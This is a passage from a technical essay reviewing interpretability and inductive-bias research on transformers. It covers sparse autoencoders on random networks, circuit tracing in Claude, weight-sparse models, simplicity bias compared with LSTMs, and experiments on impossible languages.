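The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, weakens the signal when two are, and loses everything when all three are. If each feature occurs on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, a feature shares its token with another only about 2 per cent of the time, so the layer gains more than it loses. But neither number has a meaning of its own. For example, the first is −0.5 for both code and poetry. An analyst who examined the numbers separately would see no clear pattern, although the layer stores only three simple features. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular.

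A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Researchers record vectors $x$ from the model while it processes text, and then train a separate small network on them:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

This is one common type, with its offsets left out. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero for any one vector, so $\hat x$ is closest to $x$ when the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions that recur in the data. In the example, those would be $a$, $b$ and $c$. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used lists 64 times as long as the vectors, with $k = 32$. For a model as wide as GPT-2 small, that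 gives 49,152 candidate features, with at most 32 active at a time.

Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing vectors with few directions. It doesn't check that the model's later layers use those directions for anything.

### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers can't label 49,152 features by hand, so they use a language model. It reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words for weather". To test the explanation, the researchers mark some tokens in other passages, and a language model uses the explanation to judge which passages have the right tokens marked. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

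Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores differ between trained and random transformers. They used Pythia, a widely studied family of models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one random version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In another, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings. They also tested the models before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the same token had appeared before.

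The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-weight model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the vectors from both versions with broadly similar accuracy. In smaller models, the scores separated the trained and random versions more clearly.

Even with random weights, a model turns the same token into similar vectors each time. It can therefore have a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous", which has a simple and correct explanation but required no training. Random layers also preserve superposition. If the input is a sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of the same features in new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLPs even make vectors look sparser.

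The trained and random models did differ in a way the scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Each feature's activity in the random models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens in every layer.

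A high average score is therefore poor evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. The growing spread suggests that many features of trained models are real, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But to support a claim that they understand a model, researchers need at least a comparison with a random network, and preferably an experiment in which changing a feature changes the output as their explanation predicts. Some of the readability that researchers might credit to training or to their tools comes from the text itself and from the transformer's design, which carries each token's identity up through the layers.

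### Tracing circuits in Claude

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace these links, and their method includes the kind of experiment that explanation scores lack. They began with the MLPs, which had stopped the path expansion in Anthropic's earlier work. They trained a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, to match the MLPs' outputs while keeping few features active. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

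The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active at a time and an error of 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of their test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or was more than 80 per cent confident about, so agreement on ordinary text might well be higher.

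To study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in as separate terms, so that the output matches the real model's exactly. They also hold the attention shares and the normalisation fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The features then affect each other linearly, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to the input of a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

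where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the linear routes between them. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.6 contributes 1.2 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "capital" feature contributes another 0.9, and the error terms 0.3. The target's input is 2.4, and an analyst can say where seven eighths of it came from. The full set of contributions can run to millions even for a short prompt, so the method keeps only the most influential features. This typically removes nine tenths of them and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

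Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To check this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

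Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate with a table of final digits, rather than by looking up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums or carrying as taught in school. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one group of features that estimates the size of the answer and another that works like a table for final digits, in which 6 and 9 give a 5. Together they give 95. A table of final digits needs at most 100 entries, so this part of the model is compressed. But the method is a collection of rules of thumb that a programmer would be unlikely to choose for an adding program.

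### What the tracing left out

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model was doing even in those cases.

The largest omission is attention. Because the method holds the attention shares fixed, it can trace what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. In this respect, it does worse than the earlier analysis of toy models. Ameisen and colleagues give an example that a two-layer induction circuit could handle, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt". The trace connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but omits why the model attended to that word, which is that it followed "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice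 question about the end of the Second World War, the trace omits the step in which the model picks out 1945.

Reconstruction errors can also hide everything researchers want to study. When a prompt requested malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the active terms at the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Features are also often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They work around this by grouping related features by hand, which relies on their own judgment.

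A more basic worry is that the substitute might reach the right answers differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one cause, in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Since a transcoder feature can write to every later layer, the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The outputs are still right, but the transcoder misrepresents how the model computes them. Training it to keep few features active, as is usual, can encourage this.

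Researchers at several other organisations have since reproduced and extended circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a site for sharing such results. But I think the success rate matters less for Lillicrap and Kording's argument than the size of the explanation. Thirty million features, each with its own weights to many layers, are not a short description. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. The method's description is closer to the telephone directory, which is long but can be used a few entries at a time.

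### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to limit how tangled models became during training, rather than untangle them afterward. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

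The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at a chosen level, then counted the connections among the remaining parts. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on Python code. Performance on a task dropped sharply when they removed only the parts in its circuit, which confirms that the model was relying on them.

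The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal equally over every position in the text, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Because the first head averages instead of counting, anyone who understands the circuit can predict its mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (these numbers are invented). After ten tokens, a simple list has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two and an average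 of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But in a nested list of 40 tokens the average is 0.05, and the model closes only one bracket. A stray open bracket in a comment before a simple list would have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of mistake in their model. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average too, although other mechanisms could fail in the same way.

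Predicting errors on untested inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label. But the researchers chose to study three tasks closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. Even so, the six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without starting from the task.

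Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. On the invented scaling curve used earlier, a dense model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.70. A sparse model with the same budget would only match a dense one trained with $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP, with a loss of about 2.96 to 3.11. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its capability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse training ever to produce a frontier model.

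Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model to match a dense model that has already been trained, together with maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect, and they call both results preliminary.

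*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that the same isn't true of dense models.

Sparse and dense models run almost the same code, but their circuits differ in size by a factor of 16. A transformer's short description therefore does not explain how readable it is. Gao and colleagues also allow for a pessimistic possibility, close to Lillicrap and Kording's, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

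### A structure that nobody designed

It might still be possible to find large-scale organisation in dense models without tracing every circuit. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final vector at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix for each layer:

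$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Each token therefore has a direction in the residual stream at each layer. The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

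In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a position inside the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model was asked to think of a sport and chose soccer. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby".

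The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's vectors. To test whether this small share matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, and scaled the two parts to equal size. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part. With the J-space suppressed, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex functions, according to Anthropic's own summary.

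The J-space's link to what the model can report is partly built in, because the researchers defined its directions by their effect on output tokens. Its role in silent reasoning is more surprising. The researchers compare the J-space to a global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. But they note that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops and has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

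The architecture provides a residual stream that every later layer can use, but it does not reserve any of the stream's directions for intermediate results. If the account is right, training did that. The account is the kind of simplified mid-level description that Lillicrap and Kording thought might exist. It can predict some of what the model will do, but it leaves out the 90 per cent or more outside the J-space, which includes much of what the model needs for grammar and simple recall. Nobody could rebuild the model from it.

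### Would a recurrent model be harder?

Most of the tools used to analyse transformers depend little on the architecture. A sparse autoencoder needs only vectors to train on, the Jacobian lens needs derivatives and an unembedding matrix, and an engineer can force the weights to zero in any network. The tools may therefore work just as well on a recurrent model such as Mamba, a state-space model that keeps a memory of fixed size and whose layers also add their outputs to a residual stream. If they do, that would suggest the transformer's design doesn't make it especially easy to analyse.

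Circuit tracing requires more, because it treats the movement of information between positions as linear once the attention shares are fixed. Linear attention, which the first section described, has a close equivalent. Expanding the update rule for Kimi Delta Attention from the first token to the current one gives the output at position $i$ as a weighted sum of earlier values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \beta_j\,k_j^\top M_{j+1}\cdots M_i\,q_i$$

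with $M_m = D_m(I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)$. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ take the place of attention shares. An analyst can calculate them for a given text, hold them fixed, and trace what each position contributes, just as in a transformer. Mamba's memory is also linear once its token-dependent coefficients are fixed. (An LSTM is less convenient. It computes its coefficients from its own previous output, so fixing them would hide more of the computation.)

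In a transformer, the score before the exponential depends on one query and one key, so a QK matrix can describe it. In the recurrent formula, the coefficient $a_{ij}$ also depends on every token between $j$ and $i$. Suppose a later token has the same key as an earlier one, the key has length 1, $\beta = 1$, and there is no fading. Then $k_j^\top M_m = 0$, and the later token completely erases the earlier value from the memory. No table of token pairs can represent this, because whether the earlier value survives depends on a third token.

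So the transformer has an advantage in analyzing why information moves. This advantage has been of limited use so far, because circuit tracing doesn't explain why information moves, even in transformers. It also applies to fewer layers in hybrids such as Qwen3.5. The algebra can't settle whether a recurrent model's features would be as readable as a transformer's, because that depends on the weights. Given the results on random transformers, a good explanation score wouldn't be enough to show that they are.

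## Does an untrained transformer already favour simple functions?

Random layers can look readable because they preserve structure already in the text. Some researchers go further and claim that random networks already favour simple functions, and that this is why trained networks do well on new data.

Classical learning theory suggests that a model flexible enough to fit any data should overfit, meaning that it fits the accidents of its training examples and then fails on new ones. Neural networks are flexible enough to learn images with random labels in not much more time than they need for the true ones. To explain why networks still do well on new examples, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what an architecture does before any training.

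### Drawing networks at random

Their test network takes seven binary inputs, has two hidden layers of 40 neurons and gives a single yes-or-no output. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, each with two possible answers, which makes $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers set the weights at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to 10 billion times.

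If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

which gives the most common one about 1 per cent of all draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

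A bound from algorithmic information theory links the two properties:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its outputs. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on the function. If $a=1$ and $b=0$, for example, a function that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most one in a million, and one that takes 100 bits has a probability of at most about $10^{-30}$.

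Such a bound can be understood as a way of compressing functions. Anyone who knows the architecture could, in principle, list all functions in order of how often random weights produce them. A function with a probability of one in 1,000 must be among the first 1,000 on the list, so its position takes only about 10 bits to write down. The architecture's description and the position together fully describe the function. Common functions must therefore be simple if the architecture itself has a short description, so it matters here that the transformer takes only a few hundred lines of code.

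But the bound doesn't guarantee that an architecture has any bias. The lookup table from the first section has an even shorter description than a transformer, yet filling it with random entries produces every function equally often, which the bound allows. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory can't prove a bias, so the evidence for one has to come from sampling. The bound also gives no reason to prefer a transformer to an LSTM, or the reverse, because their descriptions are about equally short.

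Suppose we drew random weights until the network fitted a set of training examples. If random weights produce a simple function with probability $10^{-3}$ and a complex one with probability $10^{-9}$, and both fit the examples, we would find the simple one a million times as often. Real training instead adjusts the weights step by step. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume, informally, that it reaches each fitting network about as often as random drawing would. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work by Mingard and colleagues found this to be roughly true for a range of architectures and datasets.

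The theory also predicts that networks will generalise poorly on complex functions. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on more complex functions, it made more errors on inputs it hadn't seen, and it didn't generalise well on random functions.

### Which components create the bias

The seven-input network is a plain MLP. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the components of such networks to find where the bias comes from. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting function. One measure splits the function into waves and counts it as complex if the high-frequency waves are strong.

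Networks with the ReLU curve, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With a sine or tanh curve, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Network width had no effect on complexity. Normalisation and residual connections lowered it, and multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raised it. A transformer therefore has some components that lower complexity and others that raise it.

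To see the net effect, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. They started from a random token and always took the most probable next one, up to 100 tokens. The sequences were relatively compressible, more so with ReLU in the MLPs and less so with tanh or sine. I find this weaker evidence than the results on small networks, because it measures how much an untrained model repeats itself, and a model could do that without favouring simple rules when it later learns from text.

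Their experiments with trained networks are better evidence that the bias matters. They built an architecture with no preference for slow or rapid waves, and found that it could be trained but was "practically useless". In another test, networks had to add several whole numbers, divide the sum, and classify the remainder. With a smaller divisor, the answer alternates more rapidly as the sum grows. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly with all three divisors tested, but gave good answers on new inputs only with the largest. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded with all three after being tuned to favour more complex functions. Others failed even with tuning, so favouring the right level of complexity wasn't enough.

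Probably no single component is essential. The bilinear transformers in the second section have no ReLU-like activation function in their MLPs, and they multiply values together. Both changes should raise complexity, yet the models' loss was almost the same as a standard transformer's. Perhaps normalisation and the residual stream provide enough bias towards simple functions without the activation function.

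### Transformers against LSTMs

If a simplicity bias is to explain why transformers replaced LSTMs, transformers must have more of it. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two designs on functions of binary strings, using a measure called sensitivity. This is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the answer:

$$\mathcal S(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with one bit flipped})\big]$$

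A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, and a random function has about 0.5. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1 because flipping any bit changes the answer. The parity of only four bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of $4/40 = 0.1$.

With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. Random LSTMs computed more sensitive ones, though still less sensitive than a typical random function. With the starting weights that developers normally use, both computed functions of low sensitivity, and the transformers' functions were somewhat less sensitive. When both were trained on 1,000 strings with random labels until they made no errors, the transformers again ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

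The contrast was much sharper when there was a rule to find. In one task, the label was the parity of four bits at fixed but unknown positions in a 40-bit string. There are 91,390 ways to choose the four positions. Transformers trained on 30,000 examples labelled new strings correctly, even when up to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted all the training examples but did little better than chance on new strings. The result reversed when the label was the parity of all 40 bits, which LSTMs learned easily and transformers struggled to learn.

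This reversal counts against the idea that transformers simply prefer functions with short descriptions. "Is the number of ones odd?" is a shorter rule than the same question about four particular bits, because the second rule must also specify their positions. By description length, the LSTM learned the simpler function and the transformer learned the more complicated one. Functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the converse can fail. Parity, for example, has low complexity but high sensitivity. So the transformer is biased toward a particular kind of simplicity, in which small changes to the input rarely change the output. That may suit tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where the answer often depends on a few words.

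Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain the results on four-bit parity, and that they don't know why LSTMs overfit there. They also report two results against their hypothesis. Transformers and LSTMs performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length, and on real sentiment data, transformers didn't consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. The transformers also overfitted with only 1,000 examples and failed to generalise well when the answer depended on five bits out of 100.

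A preference for low sensitivity can also hinder learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies errors in the input bits instead of the labels. Transformers trained on such data learn some functions and fail on others, and the paper argues that their bias makes them fundamentally less able to recover the true function. LSTMs generally fail too, so the result doesn't show that the older design is better.

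### What random layers can already do

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas tested whether a transformer has useful functions available before training, which is a separate question from whether it favours some functions over others. Their study, described in the first section, trains only the embeddings and the unembedding. If such a model succeeds at a task, its random layers can already do the task, given a suitable way to encode the tokens.

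The models had two layers, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent on four tasks.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder (modulo 199) | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 99.5 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
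| Checking whether brackets balance | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 100 |

On the marker task, the random model even had attention patterns like those of an induction head. With 1,024 dimensions, the random layers perform a great many slightly different computations, and training the embeddings places the tokens in a small set of directions where the layers happen to compute the right thing. Random layers of width 16 offer far fewer computations to choose from.

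The encoding can do a good deal of the work, though. For addition with remainder, training arranged the embeddings of the 199 numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock, so that adding becomes turning. That is a large part of the algorithm, and training put it there. The bracket task is a cleaner case because it has only four tokens, two brackets and two answers. Even with the position table left random as well, the model reached 100 per cent by training only about 8,000 numbers. (Training the unembedding alone already gave 92.3 per cent, so this task leaves less room to distinguish models.)

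Transformers with random inner layers did much worse than fully trained ones at storing facts. Zhong and Andreas trained small models on 262,144 arbitrary pairs of a key and a number. The fully trained transformer got 80.5 per cent right, and the one with random inner layers got 4.5 per cent. The random version also stored less per trained weight, 0.41 bits against 2.88, so having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the gap.

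Language needs both facts and algorithms. On simple children's stories, fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35, and a random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64. A loss of 1.35 is equivalent to choosing among about 4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.64 to choosing among about 14. The random model had about 10 million trainable weights but only matched a fully trained model of width 32 with 0.7 million. Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense. Adding more random layers didn't help.

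Zhong and Andreas also trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other small transformers. The errors rose sharply as the width of the imitated model increased from 12 to 32. So random layers can supply computations that need few dimensions, but a language model also has to learn much that random layers don't provide.

### Why a preference for simplicity suits real data

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions to be learned also tend to be simple. Suppose someone trains the seven-input network on 100 of its 128 inputs. About 268 million functions fit all the training examples and differ from one another only on the other 28 inputs. If each were equally likely to be the true one, every unseen answer would be a coin toss, and no learner could do better than another on average. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no algorithm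 can solve all problems well without strong assumptions.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems aren't a random sample of possible ones. Almost all long sequences are incompressible, but the data people care about is usually highly structured, and neural networks' biases fit that structure well. On such data, a general preference for low complexity is enough for learning.

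Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that the preference should be soft. A person fitting a curve to some points could allow only straight lines, or could allow any curve but penalise each bend. With the penalty, enough data can still justify a complicated curve. This seems right for language, where a model has to learn general rules of grammar and also millions of facts that follow from no rule, which a strict limit on complexity would exclude.

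Wilson's argument is also a reason not to attribute much to the transformer itself. He says that many kinds of model, not just neural networks, can have a soft preference for simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the bias in image-recognition networks as well, and Teney and colleagues in plain MLPs with ReLU. If such different designs share the bias, it can help explain why large networks generalise at all, but not why transformers write better code than the alternatives.

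The bias also does not determine which simple function a network will learn. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, and the probability bound sets the same limit for all of them. Teney and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits that appeared beside a band of colour. During training, both the colour and the digit predicted the right answer. The networks with the strongest simplicity bias relied on the colour, which is easier to use but useless when the colours no longer match the digits. Networks with an intermediate bias read the digits best.

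### Impossible languages

Human language provides a test of whether the transformer prefers the right simple functions. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that people are born with constraints on grammar, and so couldn't acquire some imaginable languages in the normal way. A common example is a language with a rule that depends on counting words instead of on the structure of phrases. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a transformer learns real languages more easily than impossible ones, its biases have something in common with ours.

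In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small from scratch on English and on altered versions of the same text, with five runs for each version. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. English, or the version closest to it, had the lowest perplexity in each group of versions. Random shuffling raised perplexity the most, followed by shuffles that use a fixed order for each sentence length. Reversing the text or moving verb endings to a later position made much less difference.

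*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives perplexities for GPT-2 and larger models on most of these languages. The table converts them into extra loss compared with the matching version of English. The example sentences are invented, based on "She feeds the old cat daily". R is a marker that also appears in the normal-order control text, and S marks a singular verb.

| Change | Example | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
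|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | cat She old daily the feeds | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | old She daily the feeds cat | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Every other word first, then the rest | She the cat feeds old daily | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Reversed after the marker | She feeds R daily cat old the | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fully reversed | daily cat old the R feeds She | 0.01 | −0.01 |
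| Verb ending four words late | She feed the old cat daily S | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The largest gap, from random shuffling, is the weakest evidence about bias because shuffling makes the text itself less predictable, so even a perfect learner would have a higher loss. A sentence of ten different words has 3.6 million possible orders, and choosing among them at random can raise the loss per token by as much as 1.5. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that the hard-to-learn languages are just more complex or random. It also treats GPT-2's success with some other impossible languages as enough to rule out language models as models of human learning.

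The complaint about randomness doesn't apply equally to the other rows. Someone who knows the rule can undo a fixed shuffle or a reversal, so those texts contain no more uncertainty than English. A perfect learner would have the same loss on them as on English, so any gap is due to the learner. GPT-2's gap is considerable for the fixed shuffles. For comparison, a fivefold gain in compute lowered the loss by only 0.08 in the first section's invented example. GPT-2 has almost no gap for full reversal, even though reversing English would disrupt things like the relation between a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

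Attempts to extend the result have reached different conclusions. *Anything Goes?* (2025), which tests several languages, finds some human-like biases but not full alignment with human preferences. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give ($p = 0.892$). Perplexity also varied more between real languages than between a language and its impossible versions. They left out the random shuffle, which is right if the aim is to measure bias. But they report about 81 hours of computing, at about an hour per model, which suggests only one run for each of the 81 datasets.

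A third experiment gives a reason to suspect that the procedures affect the results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, again trained once per condition, reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text. Kallini and colleagues found almost no difference for reversal. Since the design was the same, the disagreement must come from the data, how the researchers altered it, or the training.

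Jia and colleagues argue that scale settles the question, because the gaps for most impossible languages shrink in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the perplexity gap for the every-other-word language falls from 13.3 per cent with 0.5 billion weights to 10.1 per cent with 14 billion. The gap for random shuffling grows from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent, as expected if a better model gains more from word order. But the large models had learned ordinary language before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered text, so they may have learned to convert it back into English. If so, the shrinking gaps are weak evidence of what the design favours before training.

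There is also no agreement on which languages are impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ordering of the languages arbitrary, because no theory explains why one should be more impossible than another. *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) objects that the control in the test with late verb endings puts the ending right after the verb, so GPT-2 might prefer it only because the distance is shorter. A test for a preference for phrase structure would need a control with a rule such as "put the ending after the object, however long it is".

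Even people can learn some of these rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by co-authors of Kallini's original paper, cites an experiment by Musso and colleagues in which participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. The co-authors argue that the biases needed for language can be soft and useful for many other tasks, so a general learner may have them without any built-in grammar. They think researchers should ask what they can learn from the pattern of successes and failures, instead of whether models can learn impossible languages at all.

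The bias that Kallini and colleagues propose is information locality, a preference for text in which the parts that predict each other are close together. This fits their finding that shuffling within small windows does less harm than shuffling within large ones. They attribute the bias to training on next-token prediction, which can also be used to train LSTMs. Attention can compare distant tokens as easily as neighbouring ones, and the main results held when they removed GPT-2's position table. Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* that reducing the capacity of some of a model's mechanisms might encourage more locality and a closer match with human language. The original experiments used only GPT-2's architecture. To credit the transformer with the preference, researchers would have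 to train an LSTM on the same languages and find a smaller gap.

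## How much did replacing LSTMs with transformers matter?

To measure how much the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed to what language models can do, researchers usually estimate how much training compute the transformer saved. We can't infer the size of that contribution from a preference for some functions over others.

### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Extended over the years from 2014 to 2023, that rate makes training about 22,000 times more efficient. (Later work often gives the period as 2012 to 2023.)

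The estimate comes from a scaling law in which a model published later counts as if it had more weights and more data:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,a}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,b}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{h(Y-Y_0)}$$

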